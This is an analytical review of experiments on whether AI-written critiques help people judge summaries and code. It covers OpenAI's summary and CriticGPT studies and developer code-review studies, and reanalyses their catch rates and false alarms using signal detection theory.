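The conversion's most serious weakness is that the invalid complaints come from flawed answers, whereas a false alarm rate must be measured on clean ones. Statistical methods in radiology also make this distinction. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of incidental findings on abdominal CT scans, follows a recommendation to count false marks from normal cases only, but departs from it in one analysis because very few cases were normal. Saunders and colleagues had no answers certified as clean. A rater who has found a planted flaw may stop looking, and would then file fewer invalid complaints than on a clean answer. A rater who senses that something is wrong but can't find it may file more.

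The two rates also measure different things, because a hit requires finding one particular flaw while a false alarm can concern any sentence in the answer. This makes d′ look very low, so a value of 0.21 does not necessarily mean that unassisted raters could barely tell good summaries from bad. The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than either value alone, since both conditions share the problem.

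Finally, invalid complaints may cluster. If a few careless raters file several each, fewer answers receive at least one, and the real false alarm rates are lower than the Poisson formula gives. The table below therefore starts from lower unassisted false alarm rates. The second column is the break-even rate, the assisted false alarm rate at which the rise in catches from 27% to 45% would leave d′ unchanged. The third column assumes that the average number of invalid complaints again grows by 71%.

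| False alarms, unassisted | Break-even rate, assisted | Estimated rate, assisted | Estimated gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 8% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 21% | 16% | 0.18 |
| 20.5% | 37% | 32% | 0.12 |

The estimate is below break-even in every row, which points towards some improvement in judgement, but the gain is never much more than one standard error. The break-even column will be more useful to anyone who repeats the experiment with clean summaries. If unassisted raters complained about 10% of those summaries, assisted raters could complain about up to 21% before the higher catch rate stopped being evidence of better judgement.

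The practical effect was modest. Even with the critic's help and no time limit, more than half the raters missed the planted flaw. The task was not hard, since OpenAI describes topic-based summarization as something people understand well and says evaluating a summary takes about ten minutes. When the team tried the model's critiques on a different task, comparing answers, any improvement in accuracy was within noise. The experiment is good evidence that a critic no more capable than its raters can point them to flaws they would have missed, but much weaker evidence that the resulting ratings were more accurate overall.

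### Could the honest answers serve as clean ones?

The honest answers seem to be a natural control group. The same people wrote both the honest and the misleading answers, to the same questions about the same passages, and both assisted and unassisted raters received both kinds. Saunders and colleagues also treated the pairs as ground truth in a separate test of whether the model could pick the honest answer from each pair.

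But an honest writer can still make mistakes. One honest answer describes a man looking for his co-worker "at the court". An unassisted rater gave it 7 out of 7. An assisted rater copied the critic's complaint that the two men work at a golf course, and gave it 5. If the critic was right about the setting, scoring this complaint as a false alarm would penalise the rater for catching a real error. Unassisted raters often find fault with honest answers, and did so in seven of the ten published examples.

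Other complaints concern how complete a summary should be. One honest answer is a single sentence describing asynchronous programming as a way for Python to handle several tasks simultaneously. The unassisted rater thought it perfect, while the assisted rater wanted an explanation of how a waiting task frees the processor for others. Both positions are reasonable, and checking the passage would not settle the disagreement. The critic also prompted some obvious nitpicks. One assisted rater complained that a model's answer about the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury failed to identify the Treasury as the government's finance department. The critic had given this complaint a helpfulness score of only 0.17, but the rater marked it as medium severity and took two points off an answer that the unassisted rater had considered perfect.

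A comparison within pairs avoids the need for flawless answers. If assistance improves judgement, the gap between the ratings of honest and misleading answers should widen. If raters only complain more, both ratings should fall and the gap should stay about the same. In the ten published examples, the mean ratings are:

| | Honest answers | Misleading answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
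| Assisted | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

These examples are too few to support a conclusion. One assisted rater gave a misleading answer 7 out of 7 while filing a critical complaint about it, presumably by reading the scale backwards. Changing that rating to 1 would raise the assisted gap to 2.3. The examples are also a biased sample, because Saunders and colleagues drew them only from questions on which assisted raters had used a complaint from the critic about each of the three answers. That excludes every honest answer for which an assisted rater used none of the critic's complaints.

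The full data set is public and includes the critic's suggestions and the raters' complaints and ratings, so anyone could repeat this comparison without the selection. The comparison would be better still if new readers first checked the honest answers and set aside those with real errors.

New readers could also judge the complaints. In the study, the writers of the misleading answers did this. They knew which flaw they had planted and may have assumed that the rest of the answer was sound, especially where they had kept text from their own honest version. If so, they would have rejected some true complaints, and the number of invalid ones would be overstated in both conditions. The writers may also have favored the assisted complaints, many of which were in the critic's own wording. Saunders and colleagues don't report whether the writers knew which complaints came from assisted raters.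 If the writers found the critic's wording more persuasive, the valid share of 71% is too high. Judging complaints is difficult even without bias. When raters compared complaints for helpfulness, they agreed only about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers.

### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of this experiment, or a reanalysis that separates sensitivity from criterion. The closest reanalysis concerns another experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. The pairs did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts and found that on factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when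 they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

The evidence for this is indirect, since hard questions could produce both long conversations and wrong answers. The pattern was also absent for questions about long stories, which are closer to the summary task. Still, a similar division of labour could have raised the catch rate in the summary experiment. Saunders and colleagues told raters to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so a rater could have reported flaws from the part they read and relied on the critic for the rest. Together they would catch more flaws, even if the rater was no better at checking the critic's complaints.

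*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test with sound summaries. The researchers collected 96 language-model summaries of short stories from Reddit. Three freelancers judged each summary sentence by sentence without help. Three others read a list of possible inconsistencies from GPT-4, wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each, and then judged the summary as a whole. The researchers also judged every summary themselves and reviewed the errors that the assisted group reported. From all of this, they classified 60 summaries as unfaithful to the story and 36 as faithful.

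The published percentages imply that the unassisted group caught 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries (58%) and the assisted group 50 (83%). But the assisted group also rejected 15 of the 36 faithful ones, a false alarm rate of 42%. The assisted group rejected 36 summaries that the unassisted group had accepted, and was right about 21 of them. Subbiah and colleagues write that "annotators are highly influenced by the model suggestions". In one story, a woman puts a curse on the narrator's father which ruins the narrator's life. One summary called the narrator a victim of the curse. GPT-4 objected that the father was its target, and the freelancers agreed. The researchers overruled them because the narrator suffers from the curse too.

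The assisted group's figures give a d′ of about 1.18 and a c of −0.38. A proper d′ can't be calculated for the unassisted group because the researchers counted every error it reported as real, which makes its false alarm rate zero by definition. If its true false alarm rate were about 17%, the two groups would be equally sensitive. People over-report errors in summaries even without a critic. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had crowd workers mark errors in short highlights from longer descriptions, and experts who checked a sample found that slightly over half of the marked spans contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a statement in the source marked it as wrong. However, only 24% of those workers had passed the attention checks. Subbiah and colleagues' unassisted freelancers agreed with one another almost perfectly, so a false alarm rate above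 17% seems unlikely for them.

So the assisted group was probably no better at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, and may have been worse, despite catching many more errors. This may be largely because the instructions required GPT-4, the critic, to name a possible inconsistency whether or not there was one. Besides assistance, the groups also differed in what they judged. One judged single sentences and the other whole summaries, and judging sentence by sentence tends to make raters more consistent.

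## Code: what assisted reviewers caught and what else they reported

Two experiments published in 2024 tested critique assistance on computer code, with results that seem to conflict. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that reviewers overlooked fewer serious problems when an AI critic helped them, but also filed more nitpicks and false complaints. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found that professional developers who started from a ChatGPT review reported about 50% more problems than developers who started without one, but caught no more of the planted flaws. The critics in both experiments were GPT-4-generation models, so their catch rates are out of date, but the way reviewers treat a ready-made list of complaints has probably changed less.

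### Reviews that began with the critic's comments

McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. Most of the training and part of the testing used bugs that contractors had planted in ChatGPT's answers. The contractors tested each bug on an existing critic and were supposed to keep it only if the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. Nobody enforced this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. A second test set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a contractor had already caught in ordinary work. These were less severe and easier to find than the planted ones.

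CriticGPT's critiques quote parts of the code and comment on each. In one published example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a folder with a similar name would also pass. CriticGPT flagged this real security hole, but it also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the request had not mentioned writing. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstated the severity of some of its complaints about this code.

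Contractors with assistance started from a form already filled in with the critic's comments. They often kept or deleted these comments, but less often reworded them or added their own. Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They were given a description of the known bug and rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick and whether it contained a fake problem.

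Assisted reviews were substantially more comprehensive than unaided ones (less likely to miss a severe problem), but they also contained more nitpicks and false complaints. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own critiques and had fewer nitpicks and false complaints.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of this work, says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is a preference rate. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the assisted review to the unaided one in 60.4% of cases. They preferred CriticGPT's unedited critique to the unaided review in 62.8% of cases, so there is no sign that human editing made the critiques more attractive. Neither figure measures how often reviewers were right about the code.

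More real problems together with more false ones is what a looser criterion would produce, though better judgement may have contributed too. The unaided contractors evidently had a strict criterion, since they missed bugs mainly because they wrote few comments. McAleese and colleagues also found throughout the project that critiques with more complaints were more likely to include the bug. CriticGPT made about four complaints per answer in its usual setting. An unaided contractor with instructions to list at least four problems might also have caught more bugs and made more false complaints, but the experiment had no such group. (In a separate test, in which contractors had to pick the working program from a pair, critiques made no significant difference.)

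The measurements of false complaints are also less reliable than those of catches. Contractors agreed fairly well on whether a critique had caught the known bug, but considerably less well on whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. They could check a catch directly against the bug description, which didn't help them judge an obscure claim about some other line. A contractor who accepts a false complaint as a reviewer might also accept it when rating someone else's review, so the ratings may understate the number of false complaints.

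### A team that beats the critic

A critic that complains more will catch more bugs and also invent more, so its performance at one setting is only part of the picture. McAleese and colleagues used a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search to produce critiques of different lengths without retraining the model. The procedure makes the critic begin by quoting a piece of the answer, which obliges it to object to something, and generates four versions of the critique. A reward model, which predicts how highly contractors would rate a critique, scores the versions. The best two go forward, and the critic must quote another piece and continue, again in four versions each. Four rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The procedure then selects the candidate with the highest value of

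reward + λ × number of quoted pieces

where λ is a weight that the researchers choose. A higher λ favours longer critiques, although a long critique full of poor complaints can still lose because its reward is low. Four values of λ gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five complaints per critique.

The researchers plotted how comprehensive these critiques were against how well they avoided nitpicks and false complaints, which produced a trade-off curve. It resembles the curve in signal detection theory that shows every combination of hit rate and false alarm rate a judge can reach by changing only the criterion. In the simple model, d′ is constant along that curve, and a judge with a higher d′ has a better curve.

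Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than any point on the critic's curve, with fewer nitpicks and false complaints for a given level of comprehensiveness. Deleting comments at random would be unlikely to achieve this, because it would remove valid complaints as readily as false ones, while the critic's search procedure favours complaints that the reward model rates highly. The contractors must have deleted bad complaints more often than good ones, or added good ones of their own, though they added comments less often than they deleted them. So people do filter a critic's complaints, and their filtering improves on what the critic can do alone.

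It doesn't follow that the critic improved the contractors' judgement. The relevant comparison for that is with the unaided contractors' own trade-off curve, and the experiment provides only one point on it. The following numbers are hypothetical, but they fit the published pattern:

| | Flawed items reported | Clean items reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Critic alone, long critiques | 73% | 42% | 0.8 |
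| Critic alone, shorter critiques | 62% | 31% | 0.8 |
| Reviewer with critic | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |

Here the team does better than the critic, catching 69% of flawed items where the critic would catch 62% at the same 31% false alarm rate. The team also catches many more than the reviewer did alone. But the reviewer's d′ was already 1.0, so this reviewer could have reached the team's rates without any critic by complaining more readily. If the reviewer's unaided d′ had been 0.6, the same team result would have been a considerable improvement.

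Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth for CriticGPT. The unaided contractors made far fewer false complaints than the critic did, so there is no common rate at which to compare them. A second group of unaided contractors, told to report even doubtful problems, would have added another point to the human curve. The published plot is also quite different from a plot of hits against false alarms. Its axes show how often one critique beat another in a comparison, one axis combines true but trivial complaints with false ones, and every code sample used for it contained a bug.

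### Answers that a first reviewer had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases judged that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers the first had called flawless.

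The comparison of 24% with 6% mixes two effects. The assisted contractors saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and they also read its descriptions of the alleged flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, and an unaided second contractor would mark down 60 of them. If CriticGPT flags 200 answers, including 48 of those 60, then unaided contractors who saw only the 200 would mark down 24% even without the critiques. At the other extreme, if CriticGPT flags 200 answers no better than chance, unaided contractors would mark down 12 of them, and assisted contractors would mark down another 36 because of the critiques. Those 36 might have real flaws that people overlook, or they might be sound answers with convincing but false critiques.

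Some evidence suggests that the choice of answers mattered. When the researchers gave priority to answers whose critiques had high scores from the reward model, contractors found problems more often and the critiques contained fewer false complaints. Other evidence suggests that the contractors didn't simply obey the critic. In 76% of cases they did not report a serious problem even though the critic had reported one, though many of those complaints may have been true but minor. To separate the effect of selecting answers from the effect of reading critiques, the researchers would have needed to show the same selected answers to other contractors without the critiques. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of reading the critiques, but only an independent check of the answers could establish whether that effect was for the better.

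This hardly matters when the critic is used to find bad training data, because concentrating human attention on the answers most likely to be wrong is useful however the contractors reach their verdicts. But the figures are not evidence that a contractor judges a given answer four times as well with a critique.

### Professional developers with a ChatGPT review

Tufano and colleagues recruited 29 developers, with an average of eleven years' programming experience, to review six small programs, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of noughts and crosses. Each program had a Java and a Python version. The twelve versions contained 48 planted flaws in total, with one to seven in each. About two-thirds of the flaws in Python and more than three-quarters of those in Java were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated passages or comments that did not match the code.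 The rest were errors in what the program did.

The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked without assistance. In the other two, as in the OpenAI experiment, comments were already in place when the developer started. The second condition used a review by ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked simply for "a detailed code review". The third used a complete and correct list of the planted flaws. The researchers wrote this list, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was machine-generated.

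The published averages are below. The row for complaints that developers added is the total minus the suggestions they kept.

| Per review | Unassisted | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints suggested | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Suggestions kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Complaints the developer added (derived) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Complaints filed in total | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
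| Planted flaws reported, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time, mean | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

Developers with a ChatGPT review filed about four more complaints than unassisted developers, but both groups reported the same median share of the planted flaws. Planted flaws therefore made up about a sixth of the assisted developers' complaints, compared with roughly a quarter for unassisted developers. Tufano and colleagues also estimated how the ChatGPT review affected the odds of catching a planted flaw, allowing for the program, the type of flaw and the developer's experience. The coefficient was close to zero (−0.004, with a standard error of 0.351).

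The standard error is large enough that the 95% interval runs from about half to about twice the unassisted odds of catching a flaw. If unassisted developers catch a flaw half the time, the true assisted catch rate could be anywhere from 33% to 66%. In the summary experiment of Saunders and colleagues, the rise from 27% to 45% multiplied the odds by 2.2, just outside this interval. The two results may still be compatible, because the code analysis appears to treat flaws in the same review as independent, which would make the interval too narrow. Tufano and colleagues also warn that their study may have had too few participants.

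Two developers from outside the study rated the severity of the problems from 1 (no need to fix before approving the code) to 3 (must fix). The planted flaws averaged 2.2, the other problems that unassisted developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other complaints averaged 1.6. Both raters gave the lowest severity to a ChatGPT comment that called a method's logic sound but suggested explaining it in more detail. ChatGPT also missed a bug that made a program use base 8 when converting numbers to hexadecimal, which is base 16. The evidence that ChatGPT's other complaints were more trivial than the developers' own is weak, because the gap between 1.6 and 1.8 is small and the two raters agreed only modestly. It's clearer that both were less serious than the planted flaws.

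The severity ratings also don't separate false complaints from nitpicks, since both can receive a 1, and nobody counted how many of the additional complaints were false. If most were true but minor, the developers' ability to tell flawed code from sound code may not have changed. If many were false, the developers were less discerning with ChatGPT than without it, because they made more false complaints for the same number of catches.

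The number of complaints was a poor guide to the number of planted flaws. ChatGPT's longest review listed 14 complaints about a maze generator with one planted flaw, while its shortest listed none about a stopwatch program with four. The developers who reviewed the stopwatch program are the only people in either experiment known to have received a critique with no complaints, and there were too few of them to show whether such a critique made people less careful.

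### How many suggestions reviewers kept

The developers kept 7.1 of the 8.8 complaints in the average ChatGPT review, or 81%. Tufano and colleagues also give the share as 89%, without explaining the difference. The higher figure is probably the average of each developer's own percentage, which would exceed the overall share if developers deleted a larger proportion of the complaints in longer reviews. For example, if one developer keeps all of 4 complaints and another keeps 7 of 14, their average percentage is 75%, but together they keep only 61% of the complaints. The review without complaints might add a little to the gap if the researchers counted it as 100% kept.

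Developers given the complete and correct list kept practically everything, so they rarely reject valid complaints, at least clear ones about serious flaws. That list contained no false complaints, so the result doesn't show whether developers tell valid complaints from false ones. The 81% of ChatGPT's complaints that developers kept doesn't show this by itself either. If a fifth of those complaints were false, developers might have sorted them almost perfectly, or they might have deleted comments without regard to whether they were true.

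Developers on ordinary software projects treat AI suggestions very differently from reviewers in experiments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested, a significantly lower share than for suggestions from people. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI review tool in industry, developers closed 26.2% of the tool's comments without acting on them. These figures measure different things, and adopting a code change is a bigger step than leaving a comment in a review. Keeping a comment in an experiment creates no further work for the reviewer, whereas on a real project somebody has to deal with it. Reviewers in experiments may therefore be more willing to pass on doubtful complaints than they would be at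 work.

### Did the critique narrow the search?

Tufano and colleagues conclude that a critique anchors reviewers to the lines it mentions, so they neglect the rest. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) cites their experiment as evidence that starting from an AI review is counterproductive, because reviewers then look only at the code it flags. If so, a critique could raise the catch rate for the flaws it flags and lower it for all others.

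In unassisted reviews, developers commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 407 in reviews that began with the complete list and 371 in those that began with ChatGPT's comments. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition, so the totals differ because assisted developers more often commented on the same lines as one another. This overlap is a loss for a project that relies on several reviewers to notice different things.

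However, all developers who received a ChatGPT review of a given program got the same one. If they kept most of its comments, their reviews would overlap even if they had searched the rest of the program thoroughly. A better test of anchoring would compare only the comments that developers added themselves.

The number of added complaints is also hard to interpret. Developers with a ChatGPT review added 4.7 complaints, while unassisted developers wrote 7.7. But ChatGPT's review already included some of what a developer would have reported. The reviews mentioned 42% of the planted flaws on average. If they also covered 42% of the other problems a developer would have reported, about 3.2 of the usual 7.7 complaints would be redundant, leaving 4.5 to add. That is close to the observed 4.7, so the difference could arise without anchoring.

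The complete list gives a cleaner comparison because it contained only planted flaws. Unassisted developers found about half of these, or two per program, so about 5.7 of their 7.7 complaints were about other things. Developers given the complete list added 5.6 such complaints. Judging by these averages, giving developers the most serious flaws did not stop them from looking for more.

The planted flaws that ChatGPT missed are the best evidence of anchoring. If assisted developers had kept the 42% of planted flaws that ChatGPT found and caught half of the rest, as they do unassisted, they would have reported 71%, but they reported 50%. This assumes that the flaws ChatGPT missed were no harder for people than the ones it found. If unassisted developers catch 80% of the flaws that ChatGPT finds and only 28% of those it misses, which still averages 50%, the expected figure with assistance drops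 to 58%. With 24 reviews per condition, 58% and 50% are practically indistinguishable. The materials and data are public, so anyone could check how often unassisted developers caught the flaws ChatGPT missed, which would show how much of the shortfall needs explaining.

Other research makes anchoring plausible without showing how large it is. One developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* worried that reviewers would reason that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested with 85 developers whether comments from earlier human reviewers influence later ones. About 70% of the participants were prone to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. According to Tufano and colleagues' summary, though, existing comments helped reviewers find specific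 types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. Directing someone's attention to one kind of flaw helps if more of that kind are present, but hurts if the remaining flaws are different.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI review only after they have finished an unaided one. This would keep the AI review from anchoring their search, but would lose any time the critique might have saved. In their experiment, developers with either kind of critique took longer on average than those without one, though the differences were not statistically significant.

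### Why the results differ

In both experiments, assisted reviewers caught about as much as the critic had. Reviews by contractors working with CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Developers given ChatGPT's reviews, which listed 42% of the planted flaws, caught 50%, and those given a complete list caught nearly 100%. If assisted reviewers mostly pass on the critic's valid complaints and add little, whether assistance raises the catch rate depends on whether the critic catches more than an unaided reviewer. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, while ChatGPT listed slightly fewer planted flaws than developers found unaided.

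McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, on thousands of critiques of code with planted bugs, while Tufano and colleagues gave a general chatbot a one-line request. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons, partly because they contained fewer nitpicks and false complaints. In practice, a critic may still be weaker than the reviewers it assists, since the best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) catch only about a third of the known defects in real code changes.

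The unaided reviewers also differed. OpenAI's contractors wrote few comments and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved, so there was plenty a critic could add. The developers reviewed simple programs that needed no special knowledge, and wrote nearly eight complaints each without a critic. If critiques help partly by making reticent reviewers complain more, they should help less when reviewers already complain freely. The outcomes differed too. The first experiment used a contractor's opinion of whether a review missed anything severe, while the second used a count of specific flaws, most of them about maintainability. With 24 reviews per condition, the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

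### The missing clean programs

Neither experiment measured false alarms on clean code. Every program that Tufano and colleagues used contained at least one planted flaw, and both of OpenAI's test sets contained only code with known bugs.

Before Tufano and colleagues planted any flaws, two of them and a professional developer reviewed every program to make sure it was of high quality. If some participants had reviewed these original versions, with and without a ChatGPT review, the experiment would have produced a rough false alarm rate. This would have worked best for errors in what the program does. Few programs are so well written that a reviewer can't suggest a clearer name or another comment, so almost none would count as clean for maintainability.

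It is hard even to certify that a program behaves correctly. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers without human partners, later found defects in 79 of the programs that had passed an audit of their labels. Treating such programs as clean would penalise reviewers for finding real errors, as with the honest answers in the summary experiment. It would penalise assisted reviewers more often than unassisted ones, because critics are good at finding obscure bugs.

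Newer experiments with human reviewers have mostly addressed other questions. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* planted faults in all four of its files but deliberately did not score whether the 32 participants found them. It measured where they looked, and found that labelling code as AI-written made them look at it for longer. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 students and professionals chose between two AI-written repairs for a security hole, then were told, falsely, that a person had written one of them. Some participants switched to the supposedly human repair. This shows a bias about who wrote the code, but is little evidence of how people respond to complaints.

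No experiment since 2024 appears to have compared reviewers with and without an AI critique on both flawed and clean code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites Tufano and colleagues' experiment as controlled evidence against trusting AI reviews too much. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for studies that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

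*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) has the closest design. In it, 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code change. Some changes were correct and some were not, so the researchers could count acceptances of incorrect changes (misses) separately from rejections of correct ones (false alarms). Participants accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was complex, and labelling a change as human or AI-written had no detectable effect. No participants had help from a critic, but the same materials would suit a study that gave half of them a critique of the change.

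## Choosing between two answers, where readiness to complain cancels out

Researchers can get around the missing false alarm rates by showing the rater two answers to the same question, one flawed and one sound, and asking which is sound. The rater then can't condemn both. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. OpenAI's researchers tried it in both of their critique projects, and model-written critiques didn't clearly help in either.

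### Why complaining more gains nothing

A rater choosing between two answers does best to reject whichever looks worse. Suppose a critic makes the rater more suspicious of everything, so that both answers look one unit worse. The gap between them doesn't change, so the rater makes the same choice.

The flawed answer looks worse than the sound one by d′ on average. Each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1, so if the two vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The rater chooses correctly whenever the difference favours the sound answer, which happens with probability

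P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the inverse of the function z. It gives the share of the area under the bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. A rater with a d′ of 0 is right 50% of the time. Accuracy rises to 64% at a d′ of 0.5, 76% at 1 and 92% at 2.

The table applies this to the hypothetical rater from the earlier examples, who has a d′ of 1 when working alone. In the rows for selective loosening, a flag from the critic makes an answer look one standard deviation worse, which is equivalent to lowering the cut-off by that amount.

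| | Catch rate, single items | False alarm rate, single items | Correct choices, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 50% | 16% | 76% |
| General loosening | 84% | 50% | 76% |
| Selective loosening, critic knows nothing | 69% | 35% | 74% |
| Selective loosening, critic is informative | 77% | 26% | 83% |
| Rater's own d′ rises to 2 | 84% | 16% | 92% |

When raters become readier to complain about all work, their catch rate rises by 34 points, but they get no better at choosing between two answers. An informative critic raises the score on these choices to 83% even though the rater never checks a complaint. Better choices, like a higher team d′, therefore don't show that the rater's own judgement has improved.

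Researchers can get the same measure without asking anyone to choose. In a handbook chapter on signal detection theory, Landy shows that the share of correct choices equals the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms. If raters have scored single answers from 1 to 7, researchers can pair every flawed answer with every sound one and count how often the flawed one scored lower, with ties worth half. A rater who took a point off everything would not change the result, except where scores were already at the bottom of the scale. Researchers could make this calculation with the public ratings of honest and misleading summaries.

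### Preferences that remain

Even in a forced choice, people may favour the first or the second option, and Landy notes that they often do. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, derive the 76% figure only for an observer with no such preference. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed seventeen experiments from three laboratories and found little evidence that the method is unbiased. Those experiments presented the options one after another, but a rater who reads the first program carefully and skims the second could easily develop a similar preference.

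A moderate preference for one position lowers accuracy only slightly. If a rater with d′ = 1 leans towards the first position by half a standard deviation, accuracy is 89% when the sound answer comes first and 58% when it comes second. The average is 73%, compared with 76% without the preference. So a position preference can't inflate the score as long as the sound answer comes first half the time. But if critiques only removed the preference, accuracy would rise by three points with no change in d′, which could mislead a comparison. Reporting accuracy separately for each position would reveal this.

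The √2 in the formula is also open to doubt. Yeshurun and colleagues rejected it for their own experiment, and it assumes that the two impressions are independent. Two programs that solve the same problem may both look suspicious because the problem is hard, and that shared suspicion cancels when the rater compares them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the impressions, a d′ of 1 gives 84% correct. Comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the same pairs is therefore safer than converting either score into d′.

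When ties are allowed, the rater's criterion matters again, because the rater must decide how large a difference justifies a choice. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three people compared pairs of long answers that differed in factual accuracy. They called 18% of pairs a tie and agreed with the known truth on 76.8% of the rest. Counting each tie as half right lowers their score to 72%. The raters had no critiques, so these figures only indicate how hard such comparisons are without help.

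### Two early tests

Saunders and colleagues began with comparisons. They hoped to show that a critique helped a single rater choose more accurately, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the ground truth. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. The improvements from the model's critiques were too small to distinguish from noise, although assistance made comparisons faster. The team dropped comparisons because they needed far more labelling to show an effect, and later turned to collecting complaints.

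Five unassisted people make a poor ground truth for measuring whether critiques help. If all of them overlook a flaw, an assisted rater who notices it counts as wrong. Suppose each unassisted person picks the better answer 64% of the time and they err independently. A majority of five is then right only 75% of the time. If a critique raises one rater's true accuracy from 64% to 76%, that rater's agreement with the majority rises only from 57% to 63%, so the measured gain is half the true gain. If people tend to miss the same flaws, the unassisted rater also gets credit for shared mistakes, and the measured gain could be even smaller.

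McAleese and colleagues had a much better ground truth. They used difficult competition-style programming problems, where a suite of tests determines whether a program works. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT to get pairs in which one program passed and the other failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the program that passed and could not run any code. When shown critiques, they saw one for each program, written by an early critic model of GPT-4's size that did not yet use the search procedure behind the later results.

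Accuracy fell steeply from the easiest problems to the hardest, so critiques had room to help. They improved accuracy slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant, and McAleese and colleagues describe their findings as broadly negative. They suspect this was because more computing went into finding convincing wrong programs, which took many samples, than into critiquing them, since each program got only one critique. The critics could not spot the bugs.

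### Did the critiques only make raters complain more?

Critiques may only have made raters complain more. In both projects, assisted raters reported more flaws when they were free to complain, but they did not make clearly better choices between two answers. These were the only tests in either project where raters could not score higher just by complaining more. If critiques had greatly improved people's judgement in general, at least one of these tests should have shown it.

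But if the critic missed the bugs, the result is weak evidence about how raters use good critiques. In the example above, a rater who checks and rejects every complaint from such a critic scores 76%. A rater who becomes more suspicious of everything also scores 76%, and one who treats the flags as votes scores 74%. The experiment would need a very large sample to tell these raters apart. The critic in the main code experiment caught most of the planted bugs, so the rise in catches there came from a much more useful critic than the flat result here.

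The restrictions on the contractors also made checking harder. In the main code experiment, contractors could run programs and look things up, and they usually took much longer. A contractor who reads that a program fails on an empty list, but has to trace a competition solution by hand within twenty minutes, may have to trust the complaint or ignore it.

Critiques can also leave out information the model has about an answer's flaws. Saunders and colleagues had their model pick the honest summary from pairs of honest and misleading ones. It did better using its own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw than using the score of its best complaint, however many complaints it generated. Raters who saw only the complaints were missing some of the information the model could have given them.

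Low statistical power is another problem, and neither appendix gives the number of comparisons. An experiment needs about 260 choices per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d′ from 1 to 1.5, which would raise accuracy from 76% to 86%. The rough estimate for the summary experiment is a rise from 0.21 to 0.33, which would raise accuracy only from 56% to 59%. Detecting that would take about 3,500 choices per condition. Forced choice is inefficient because guesses are right half the time. According to Lesmes and colleagues, estimates from yes-or-no tasks in perception experiments vary only about a quarter to a half as much as forced-choice estimates from the same number of trials.

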